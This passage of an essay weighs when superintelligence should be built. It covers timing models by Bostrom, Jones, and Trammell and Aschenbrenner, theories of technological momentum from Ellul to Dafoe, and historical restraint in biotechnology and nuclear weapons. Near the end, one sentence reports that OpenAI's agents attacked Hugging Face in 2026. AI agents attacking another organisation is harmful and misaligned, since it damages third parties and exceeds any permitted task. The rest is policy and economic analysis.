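Building now has an expected value of 80. The best date is about year 7, when the risk has fallen to 4.2 per cent and the expected value is 89.3. If the risk in a given year is *r*, waiting one more year raises the chance of success from 1 − *r* to 1 − 0.8*r* but multiplies the prize by 0.99. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only while *r* is above 4.8 per cent.

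Building now is best if waiting removes no risk. It is also best if the loss from delay is 5 per cent a year, because the threshold then rises to 20.8 per cent, just above the initial risk. Two people who agree that the risk is 20 per cent can therefore differ by seven years on when to build.

Suppose a rival will build in year 3 with a 30 per cent risk, and its success would do the world as much good as yours. The expected value is 67.9 if you are still waiting then, and 87.1 if you build just before the rival. The rival's fixed date therefore gives you a reason to hurry when you would otherwise wait, even though, unlike in the earlier payoff example, neither developer gains anything from winning. That reason depends entirely on the rival being less careful than you. If its risk in year 3 were 10.2 per cent, the same as yours, you would lose nothing by letting it go first. Building today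 would still be a mistake, because you would lose three years of safety work.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom (2003) argued in *Astronomical Waste* that a utilitarian who cares about everyone who might ever live should prioritize reducing existential risk over speed. On his most conservative estimate, each second's delay in settling the galaxies near our own forfeits more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a minute fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

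This does not mean that anyone should wait that long. If each year's delay reduced the prize in the timing example by only a billionth, the best date would be around year 79, because by then there would be almost no risk left to remove. If each year of waiting carried a 0.1 per cent chance of some other catastrophe, the best date would be earlier, around year 17. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to lower total risk only if the risk from AI is high relative to risks from other sources, such as synthetic biology, which superintelligence might help to control.

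### Wealth against survival

Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in order to become richer. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a fixed chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until

value of a year of life / a year's consumption = growth rate / annual risk

In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. At an annual risk of 2 per cent, the right-hand side is 5, which is already below that ratio, so society should stop at once. At 1 per cent it is 10, so society should continue until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption.

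In Jones's model, how long society should use AI before stopping depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, society should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If money loses its value faster, as in the common assumption of a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when it would be 57 per cent richer and would have taken a 4 per cent risk of extinction. These results depend on annual risks that Jones describes as "completely made up".

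His second model has a single gamble, taken now or never. With the same coefficient of 2, growth of 10 per cent a year justifies a risk of at most 4.9 per cent. Even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1 per cent, because it would make a year of an average American's life only a sixth more valuable, and ordinary growth would deliver part of that gain anyway. If AI also extended life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk with 10 per cent growth would rise to 29 per cent. So for people who are already comfortable, the case for a large gamble depends much more on medical advances than on greater wealth.

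Jones counts people not yet born as well as those alive, but discounts the future. When he lowers the discount rate and keeps the medical gains, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent. His result differs from that of *Astronomical Waste* because refusing the gamble in his model denies longer lives to every later generation, while Bostrom assumed that the benefits would only be delayed. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and in the corrected version a pause is best in some cases.

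### Whether speed shortens the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that going faster can be safer. In their basic model, the danger in any year depends on the level of technology. If the most advanced levels are safe but the world has to pass through dangerous ones to reach them, moving faster means fewer years of exposure. For example, if the dangerous period lasts 100 years and carries a risk of 0.5 per cent a year, humanity has a 61 per cent chance of surviving it. At twice the speed, the chance is 78 per cent. Stopping halfway would eventually be fatal, because even a small annual risk makes disaster almost certain if it continues for ever.

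They also argue that richer societies will pay more for safety, so risk should rise and then fall as technology advances, as some economists think pollution does. A later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that if safe AI takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less exposure to risk. That is true if the danger comes from living with each level of AI, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish from transition risk, the danger of developing something new. If each new system is an experiment that could end in disaster, going faster does not reduce the number of experiments, and it makes them more dangerous if it leaves less time for safety work before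 each one. The fear of losing control of a superintelligence is mostly about transition risk, so the model gives little support to racing towards one.

The basic result also assumes that every technology speeds up equally, but AI companies are mainly accelerating one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that differential development, such as speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens, may lower risk more than a general acceleration. A commenter in a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that wealth may not bring caution, because fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich a society becomes.

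In the model, success means that civilisation never destroys itself. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that the argument fails if risk is low today but will peak very high, as it might with AI. The argument still holds by the model's measure, but somebody who cares mainly about the next few centuries could reasonably prefer to stay at today's level of technology. At a constant risk of 0.01 per cent a year, humanity would have a 95 per cent chance of surviving another 500 years.

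### What is best for people alive now

Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only existing people. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, and so could expect to live about 1,400 years. Building it immediately raises life expectancy if the risk of extinction, *x*, satisfies

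(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

These limits come from comparing now with never, so they do not show that now is the best time. In the timing example, building now is better than never building at any risk below 100 per cent, and waiting seven years is better still. Bostrom therefore adds the possibility that safety improves with time. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits, among others, for someone who does not discount the future:

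| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at start | 20% risk at start | 50% risk at start | 80% risk at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The short waits depend heavily on how Bostrom models death. In this model the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

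(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual death rates before and after superintelligence, and *k* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. To give people an average of 40 years, Bostrom sets *m*₀ at a constant 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies a rate of only 0.75 per cent, because much of the world's population is young and most of its deaths are decades away. With the lower rate, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about 11 years. The death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, which would shorten the wait somewhat, but it would take decades to reach 2.5 per cent.

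Bostrom's more elaborate model supports the motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should hurry to build a system capable of superintelligence, then pause before deploying it fully, because researchers learn most from studying the system itself. He assumes that once the system exists, safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, 25 per cent for the following year, and much more slowly after that. If the system is five years away, the risk starts at 20 per cent, and safety improves by 5 per cent a year until the system is built, the best pause is about nine months. If developers could also choose when to build it, they should build it immediately and pause for 16 months.

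That conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that safety work is slow before the system exists and very fast afterwards. Amodei also thinks researchers learn more from capable models, but nobody has measured such differences in speed. The plan also requires a developer to stop when deployment is most tempting. Bostrom notes that today's leader is only a few months ahead, so a rival could end the pause before it had done much good.

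Bostrom does not claim that his models settle policy. A pause that came too early could make people less willing to pause again when it mattered, and an exemption for national security could move the work into the military. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, summarised *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* under a heading ending "so we should go for it", which goes further than Bostrom does. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reply that appears to be Bostrom's says he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view.

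### Which inputs have evidence behind them

| Input | Evidence | Effect on the best date |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths during a delay | Good population statistics | More deaths make it earlier |
| Lives saved by superintelligence | None yet; actuarial tables show only how long people would live without ageing | More lives saved make it earlier |
| Value of money compared with life | Studies of what people pay to avoid danger | If money matters less, there is less reason to hurry for growth |
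| Risk at the start | Expert opinions that differ enormously | A higher risk usually makes it later |
| Fall in risk with waiting | No direct measurement | Very slow and very fast falls both make it earlier |

The last row matters most for the dispute over pacing. Bostrom tries values from zero to 99 per cent a year, and depending on the value, a person who puts the initial risk at 50 per cent could be right to build immediately or to wait for most of a decade. Researchers could try to estimate the value by tracking how often successive models misbehave in tests, but the models become more capable at the same time, and a safer chatbot is only weak evidence about a future superintelligence.

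Developers do not have to choose the launch date in advance, so evidence can affect it, even though evidence cannot settle how much future people matter or whether a year of life in 2100 counts for less than one today. Bostrom also models a developer who does not know the initial risk and tests the system as safety work proceeds. Testing helps only if the developer is willing to wait when a system fails. If the system is five years away and safety improves by 5 per cent a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In another of his scenarios, testing shortens the pause by about two years, because systems that keep passing can launch sooner.

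## Theories of how technologies gain momentum and when they can be redirected

People can choose the best date for superintelligence only if someone has the power to change when it arrives. Historians, economists and sociologists have argued for decades about how much power people have over their technologies. Nearly all of them now think people have some control over technology, but not complete control. They disagree about when people have it and how they lose it.

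### A single path for machines

In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul was pessimistic about whether people could redirect technology. He wrote about "technique", by which he meant the most efficient method in any field, including office work and medicine as well as manufacturing. He argued that once people can measure which of two methods works better, they no longer have a real choice between them. He also argued that technique keeps growing without a plan because each new method causes problems that require further methods, much as cars led to traffic lights, driving tests and accident insurance. His broad survey of industry, government, propaganda and medicine makes it plausible that people usually choose efficiency, but he did not look systematically for cases where they refuse it. For example, many countries keep juries although a judge sitting alone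 is quicker and cheaper.

The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) argued more narrowly, in *Do Machines Make History?*, that the technology of production advances along a single path, at least in societies that want to develop it, so a society must master the hand-mill before the steam-mill and electricity before nuclear power. His evidence was that people in different places often invent the same thing at about the same time, that inventions rarely leap far ahead of what already exists, and that scientists can predict in outline what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years. He expected the order to be fixed because engineers cannot use knowledge that nobody has yet, and because a machine needs other industries around it. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, for example, struggled to fit a piston to its cylinder because metalworking was still too crude.

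The best known of these arguments is based on simultaneous invention. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and for Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office. Such coincidences show that an invention did not depend on any particular inventor, but it may still have depended on many people working on it. Suppose that many people are working on a problem, each with a small chance of success, and that on average three of them would solve it independently within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 95 per cent, and it barely changes if one person gives up. If nine-tenths of them stop, the average falls to 0.3 and the chance of a solution falls to 26 per cent. Simultaneous invention is therefore good evidence that one company's restraint achieves little, but it does not give much reason to think that restraint by nearly every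 company would be equally ineffective.

Even if discoveries come in a fixed order, people may not use them promptly. Hero of Alexandria described a steam engine in antiquity, but nobody built an industry on steam until the eighteenth century. *Time for a Change*, a study of how innovations spread, reports that inventions typically take 15 to 40 years to come into use and that people ignore most of them. The order may also be looser than Heilbroner thought. *No True Scotland* collects surprising differences between the technologies of premodern societies and argues that these societies had more paths open to them than people tend to assume. These cases are weaker evidence about today, when engineers everywhere can read the same papers.

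Heilbroner separately argued that machines shape the society that uses them. A steam-mill needs workers gathered in one place on one schedule, and managers to supervise them, so it changes society whoever owns it. Marx wrote that the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist, but because the Soviet Union ran much the same machines as capitalist countries, Heilbroner thought "industrial manager" would have been nearer the truth. He also passed on a warning from the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan that engineers had credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices, although Japanese offices employed women and had hardly any typewriters. Heilbroner settled for what the philosopher William James called "soft determinism".

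He thought determinism was strongest in a particular period of history, when markets and science were driving technology forward and the public means of controlling it were still "rudimentary". If he was right, a technology looks unstoppable partly because institutions are weak. His article is therefore a poor argument against regulating AI, since he expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology.

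### The bicycle and the tomato harvester

In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued that designs emerge from disputes between groups who want different things, and they used the bicycle as their example. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s because it was fast and riding it took nerve. Many women and older men thought it was dangerous and wanted something lower. John Boyd Dunlop's air-filled tyre of 1888 reduced vibration, but racing cyclists did not mind vibration, and some of them laughed at the tyre until riders using it began to win races. Both groups now wanted the tyre, for different reasons, and the dispute ended. Pinch and Bijker call this closure. On their account, the invention of the modern "safety" bicycle took from 1879 to 1898.

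If designs settle in this way, people who join the dispute early can change the result. But the tyre fits this account poorly, because once racing cyclists cared about speed, no amount of interpretation could have made the slower tyre win. A constructivist would reply that they had to care about speed before a faster tyre could persuade them.

The political theorist Langdon Winner traced the fear of runaway technology through political thought in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). In a 1993 essay, "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty", he complained that constructivists explain where technologies come from but say little about how those technologies then affect people. He also thought that studying the groups who took part in a dispute leaves out everyone who had no say in it. His earlier work gives an example, the mechanical tomato harvester that researchers at the University of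 California developed. Only large farms could afford it. By Winner's figures, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and mechanisation had eliminated some 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. The effects were political even though nobody had plotted against the small growers, and a different machine, or different rules about who paid for the research, could have changed them.

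### Electric power, stage by stage

The historian Thomas Hughes thought each side was right about a different stage in a technology's life, with society shaping a system while it is young and the system shaping society once it matures. In *American Genesis* he wrote that people mistakenly associate technology with objects such as cars and computers, and overlook the large systems behind them. His main example was electric power. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) quotes his assumption that historians can study all large-scale technology in the same way.

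At the stage of invention, Thomas Edison's electric lamps had to compete with gaslight on price. Copper wire was expensive, so he looked for a high-resistance filament, which could give the same light with less current and thinner wires. His first power station, in 1882, turned only 2.5 per cent of the energy in its fuel into electricity, according to Hirsh and Sovacool in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*.

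Engineers in Chicago and London had access to the same technology, but local politics produced different versions of the system as it spread. Chicago had 20 competing electricity companies in 1892, and by 1907 the entrepreneur Samuel Insull had combined them into a near-monopoly. London's local authorities guarded their independence, and in 1913 the city still had 65 electricity suppliers and ten different frequencies.

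As a system grows, engineers concentrate on whatever part is holding the rest back. Hughes called this a reverse salient, after the term for a section of a military front that lags behind. Edison's direct current could not travel far without heavy losses. Transformers solved this in the late 1880s by letting companies send alternating current over long distances. Insull then bought larger and larger steam turbines, from 5 megawatts in 1905 to 208 in 1929, because a large turbine produced cheaper electricity than several small ones. Serving a wider area also helped. *Momentum*, an introduction to Hughes's concept, explains that customers use power at different times of day. If a factory needs 10 megawatts in the daytime and the homes nearby need 10 in the evening, one 10-megawatt plant can supply both.

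The next stage is technological momentum, which Hughes described as a "mass of technological, organizational and attitudinal components" that tends to keep its speed and direction. Banks profited from lending to the power companies, manufacturers from selling them turbines, and universities from training their engineers. In *Managing Change*, Hughes describes consulting engineers who, between 1910 and 1930, treated finance, new institutions and political power as ways to bring their technology into use. In 2004 money, the price Americans paid for a kilowatt-hour fell from 544 cents in 1892 to 10 cents by 1970. Electricity consumption grew by 12 per cent a year from 1900 to 1920 and 7 per cent a year from 1920 to 1973, about 350-fold in all. People chose their appliances and companies planned their factories on the assumption that power would stay cheap.

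Regulation added to the momentum. Insull argued for it as early as 1898, because a state commission would make his monopoly legitimate, reassure investors and protect him from cities that wanted to take over his company. Hirsh and Sovacool describe how the utilities then captured the commissions, which had little money and attracted little public attention. People who want to slow AI through regulation have reason to worry about this example, because rules can make the largest companies more secure and therefore harder to redirect.

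But technologies can also lose momentum. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, adds the three phases in its title to Hughes's list. American power companies began to lose momentum in the 1960s and 1970s. Their most efficient plants and their units larger than 1,000 megawatts broke down too often, so electricity stopped getting cheaper. The energy crisis of 1973 then raised the price of fuel, and customers turned against the companies. In 1978 Congress passed the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act. An obscure part of it encouraged small plants that produced both electricity and useful heat, and these turned out to be cheap enough to compete. Regulators began to doubt that the large companies were natural monopolies.

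Hughes wrote that momentum can change through "a confluence of contingency, catastrophe and conversion", and the American case had all three: a clause with unforeseen effects, an energy crisis, and officials who changed their minds. The law also came after the large plants had stopped improving. Nobody can tell from this case whether the law would have worked in 1955, when each new generation of plants still made electricity cheaper.

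### Early ignorance and late expense

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the same pattern as a dilemma for governments. While a technology is young, they can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. He cited an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Collingridge still thought control was possible, and he advised governments to prefer technologies whose mistakes would be cheap to correct, to keep alternatives available, and to search for signs that they had been wrong.

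A standard model of path dependence, in which early events have lasting effects, shows how a technology becomes harder to redirect. An urn starts with 8 red balls and 2 white ones. A ball is drawn at random and returned with another of its colour, and this is repeated many times. The balls represent customers of two technologies, and each draw adds a new customer who copies an existing one. Red's expected final share equals its starting share, 80 per cent. If somebody adds 5 white balls at the start, red has 8 balls out of 15, and its expected final share falls to 53 per cent. The chance that white ends up with the majority rises from 2 per cent to 40 per cent.

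If that person waits until there are 800 red balls and 200 white ones, adding the same 5 white balls cuts red's expected share only to 79.6 per cent, and cutting it to 53 per cent takes 500. Waiting does make the outcome easier to predict. With 8 red balls and 2 white ones in the urn, the final share of red typically ends up about 12 percentage points from its expected value, but with 800 and 200 it ends up only about one point away.

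However, a late intervention can still work if it changes the rule for adding balls. Suppose that once white is behind by 800 to 200, drawing a white ball adds two new white balls instead of one. White catches up when there are about 3,200 balls of each colour, so the urn has to grow a little more than sixfold. It would have to grow by roughly the same factor if the new rule began at 8 to 2. PURPA worked partly this way, because it obliged power companies to keep buying electricity from small producers. Economists study policies that shift the rewards for innovation under the heading of directed technical change.

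In the urn, neither colour is better than the other, but with real technologies people often dispute whether one is better. The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that the QWERTY keyboard had survived because of an early lead, since typists learned the layout most machines had and companies bought the machines most typists knew. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that there was little good evidence that any rival layout was faster. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in February 2025 that many claims of path dependence are "probably overstated". In the modified urn, white overtakes red from far behind because each white ball brings more new ones. A better technology may overcome a rival's early lead in the same way.

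### Selection by competition

Dafoe had studied technological determinism as an academic. He found that other scholars mostly used the term as an accusation, and in a 2015 article he set out to separate the different claims people used it for.

Some theories concern technological politics, in which people build their political aims into physical things. Broad, straight boulevards made it easier for cavalry to put down riots in Paris, and critics allege that the planner Robert Moses built bridges on the roads to New York's beaches too low for buses, to keep out Black residents without cars. Momentum, by contrast, requires no political aim. Once a city has spread out to suit cars, for example, it is hard to create a dense centre for pedestrians. Writers such as Ellul went much further and claimed that technology has a logic of its own, which people mostly serve. Dafoe thought these writers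 had noticed real patterns but had not convincingly explained what caused them.

Dafoe calls his own account military–economic adaptationism. Historians of technology often say that a new device opens a door but forces nobody to go through it. Dafoe answers that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology at first, but if one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Christopher Bertram's *International Competition in Historical Materialism* had made a similar argument about whole societies, that more advanced technology raises a society's chance of surviving economic and military conflict but does not guarantee it.

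How quickly this happens depends on how large the advantage is. If one country has 1 per cent of the world's resources and its share grows by 2 per cent a year relative to everyone else's, it will take about 230 years to reach half. At 20 per cent a year, it will take about 25. A government can resist a technology with a small advantage for generations before losing out to competitors, but it may have only a few years if AI gives its users a very large advantage.

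The theory explains why a trend can continue even if hardly anyone benefits from it. Dafoe gives the example of farming, which may have left the typical person less healthy for thousands of years. A farming society could still feed more people than a foraging one, and therefore more soldiers. So competition favours whatever makes a society powerful, whether or not it is good for the people in it. Accelerationists who rely on this theory to show that AI will spread cannot also use it to show that AI will make people's lives better.

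Dafoe expects the theory to hold only under some conditions, and the one he stresses most is scale. Over centuries and across many societies, competition has time to remove the groups that chose badly, while in one company over a few years, individuals' choices matter a great deal. The constructivists studied the small scale with suitable methods, so they could be right about the bicycle and still be wrong to dismiss long-run trends. The theory also requires rivals that can take resources from one another, and a technology that helps them do so. A country that bans AI companions for children, for example, is in no danger of being conquered because of the ban. Dafoe also thinks that in a crisis a great deal depends on the character and ideas of a few individuals, which is partly why he went to work at DeepMind.

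Governments can also reduce competition through alliances and treaties, so its intensity is partly a matter of choice. Conquest has eliminated very few states since 1945, and competition between major powers now operates mainly through leaders who copy a rival because they fear falling behind. These leaders act on their beliefs about a technology, which may be wrong.

Some critics therefore object when people speak as if human-level AI were certain to arrive, because they say this deprives citizens of the chance to imagine something else. Taylor Dotson (2015) regards belief in determinism as a barrier to democratic control of technology, and extends the criticism to Silicon Valley's talk of "permissionless innovation". Dafoe replies that campaigners need an accurate picture of what they can change, or they will waste their effort where the system resists change (also quoted in the summary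 in *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*). Both points can be true, since campaigners who underestimate competition will fail, while officials who overestimate it may give up on an agreement they could have reached.

### When forecasts bring about what they predict

In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is failing, and the bank fails because depositors rush to withdraw their money. If the bank had already lost their money, the rumour would not have fit Merton's definition, because it would have been true and would only have brought the collapse forward. Someone who calls the arrival of superintelligence a self-fulfilling prophecy therefore has to show that it would not have arrived, or not nearly so soon,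 if fewer people had expected it.

Moore's law is the usual example of a technological forecast that helped to make itself true, and Gordon Moore later called it a self-fulfilling prophecy. In 1965 he expected the number of components on a chip to double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. From the 1990s the semiconductor industry published roadmaps that set out, years in advance, how small components should be and what equipment factories would need to make them. A chipmaker gains little from a new factory process if the makers of lenses and chemicals aren't ready for it. The roadmaps gave all of them a reason to aim for the same date.

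But belief alone was not enough. Around 2000 Intel expected its processors to run at 10 gigahertz within about a decade, but heat kept them to roughly 4. The roadmaps also show that an entire industry can plan its pace. It could in principle use the same method to set a slower schedule, although competitors, who gain from keeping to a fast schedule, would be tempted to break a slow one.

Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how promises of this kind gain force. The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente showed in the 1990s how a promise can become an obligation. Scientists say what a field could achieve, and funders who accept the promise start to treat it as a target. A laboratory that ignores the target then seems to be falling behind, even if nobody has shown that it is achievable. Many such promises still fail. Governments and carmakers spent heavily on hydrogen cars in the 2000s,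 but carmakers sold very few.

The political scientists Fisher and Severini apply this reasoning to AI. People who believe that human-level AI is inevitable and will transform society have a strong reason to build it first. Fisher and Severini argue that if its arrival does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Their example is Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who wrote in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that a radical transformation was on its way. Suleyman sometimes explains this by demand, costs and incentives, and sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself. If incentives are the explanation, his own forecast is one of the causes of the transformation, because he directs so much investment.

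Their argument resembles the earlier race example, in which a small change in what each government expected of the other decided whether both paused. It is plausible but hard to test. Investors may expect powerful AI because AI has improved quickly, in which case progress caused the belief at least as much as the reverse. Forecasts can also attract money for data centres without ensuring that the models run there will work.

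### What the theories predict for AI

| Theory | What it predicts for AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbroner's fixed path | Separate developers reach the same abilities in much the same order | Independent developers go on following different paths |
| Social construction | Designs and uses stay open while groups still disagree about them | One design wins everywhere, whatever its users want |
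| Hughes's momentum | AI becomes harder to redirect as money, skills and rules gather around it, until there is a shock | A large and lasting change of course without a shock |
| Collingridge's dilemma | Proof of serious harm comes once change is expensive | Early tests reveal the main harms in time |
| Dafoe's competition | Restraint fails where AI gives rivals a decisive advantage, unless they limit their rivalry | A country gives up such an advantage for decades and loses nothing |
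| Self-fulfilling expectations | Spending rises and falls with belief in powerful AI | Spending continues after investors stop believing |

Chinese and American laboratories have built models with similar abilities within months of each other. This is only weak evidence for the fixed path Heilbroner described, because Chinese laboratories also train on the outputs of American models, as ChinaTalk noted, whereas Bell and Gray worked more or less independently. Winner's complaint also applies to AI. Companies and their customers are deciding what AI is for, and people whose jobs depend on the answer, such as the Amazon employees who objected to their managers' talk of inevitability, have much less influence.

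Some parts of AI are closer to Hughes's stage of momentum than others. Investment is already very large, and companies have begun to draw power stations, universities and governments into the industry, much as Insull did. But in February 2025 Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours estimated that AI accounted for at most 0.1 per cent of total revenue in the economy. That share has grown quickly since, but few people have yet reorganised their lives around AI as Americans once did around cheap electricity. AI laws are newer still, so legislators may find it easier to change how people use AI than to persuade investors to write off their data centres.

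AI hardware also wears out faster than a power grid. If companies stopped buying AI chips and a fifth of the remaining stock failed or became obsolete each year, about a third would be left after five years. If they stopped building power stations that last 40 years, 88 per cent of capacity would be left after the same period. The AI industry must therefore keep investing, and each round of investment gives governments and lenders a chance to set conditions. But trained models and the knowledge of how to build them do not wear out, so buying fewer chips would limit the scale of AI without undoing its development.

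Hughes's remark about catastrophe and conversion fits the events of 2026 fairly well. Amodei called for a slowdown after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and other executives soon agreed. But AI had been improving quickly until then, whereas American power plants had stopped improving years before Congress acted. If stagnation was what weakened the power companies, a frightening accident may bring only a short pause in AI development, with companies returning to their old course when the fear fades.

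The next large fall in investors' confidence would help test these explanations of AI's momentum. If companies cut their AI spending within a few months, that would suggest the spending had depended mainly on expectations. If they kept spending because they had already built the data centres and hired the staff, that would support Hughes. If private investors left and governments paid for the work because they feared each other, that would support Dafoe. Advocates of restraint would then need an agreement between governments, since persuading investors would no longer slow the work much.

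## What past attempts to hold back a technology show

Theories of momentum and competition suggest when people might hold back a technology. Two research projects have collected cases to find out how often they have done so. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, then a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, surveyed technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, often while others thought the technologies were inevitable. He names six causes of long delays and ten groups of abandoned projects. For example, English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The physicist Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, was never built, and a Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. Maas also kept a longer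 list, with what he calls subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was in each case and how well the case transfers to AI.

He concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would expect given the interests of the people involved. He did not count the dangerous technologies that people built anyway, so his survey shows that restraint happens but not how often.

Grace's research group used a narrower definition. For AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, it looked for cases where someone could expect to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, and had investigated three by October 2023. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven more that they considered plausible, including fracking and genetically modified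 crops, and three that did not fit the definition.

One of the three investigated cases is geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, which might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Another is nuclear power, where restrictions in some countries led to the loss of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. The last is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. In its list, the group estimates that 100,000 to a million lives were lost because these trials weren't used early against COVID-19, though Rick Korzekwa, who summarised the three studies in April 2023, wrote more cautiously of "many thousands".

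In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary from AI Impacts, Korzekwa concludes that social norms can stop even very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. Regulators tend to be cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but hardly ever for rejecting something good. He also thinks that individual scientists have unusual influence while a field is young. For example, climate scientists avoided research on geoengineering for decades, until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. His main doubt is whether anyone was really tempted to pursue the abandoned technologies, since much of society's gain from cheap nuclear power or faster vaccines would not have gone to the companies making the decision.

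### Recombinant DNA, cloning and edited embryos

In a July 1974 letter, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg asked biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or tumours might escape and infect people. The request had no legal force, but historians know of no laboratory that ignored it. The field was small, its leading figures had signed the letter, and most of its money came from public grants.

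The letter also called for an international meeting to decide what should happen next. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with precautions that depended on the risk of each experiment. Some experiments would require weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and a few stayed off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants, and it began relaxing them within three years because no harm had appeared.

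The full moratorium on recombinant DNA research lasted seven months. The best-known breach of the rules that followed came in 1977, with money at stake, when a San Francisco team competing to clone the insulin gene used a carrier molecule that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. The team later said it had destroyed the results. Human insulin made by bacteria went on sale in 1982.

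The taboo on cloning people has lasted much longer. After Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, dozens of countries outlawed reproductive cloning. The United Nations agreed only on a non-binding declaration, and the United States has no federal law against it. A company linked to the Raëlian religious movement claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but never offered proof, and nobody has credibly claimed one since. The taboo was easier to keep because cloning was unreliable, with Dolly the only success in 277 attempts, and because few would-be parents need it to have a child.

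Editing embryos has more obvious uses, such as preventing inherited disease, and in this case a scientist did break the norm against using it to create babies. The organisers of an international summit in 2015 had called it irresponsible to create edited babies before researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace counts this field as one in which countries have held back without an explicit agreement. The case shows that a small team could break the norm in secret, but also that doing so carried serious consequences. In 2025 American start-ups began raising money for research on editing embryos, so the norm may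 soon be harder to maintain.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There were six that year, or seven counting India, which had tested a device but had no arsenal. There are nine today. According to Maas's Verfassungsblog essay, governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes. If nine survive, governments gave up or reversed between 71 and 76 per cent of them.

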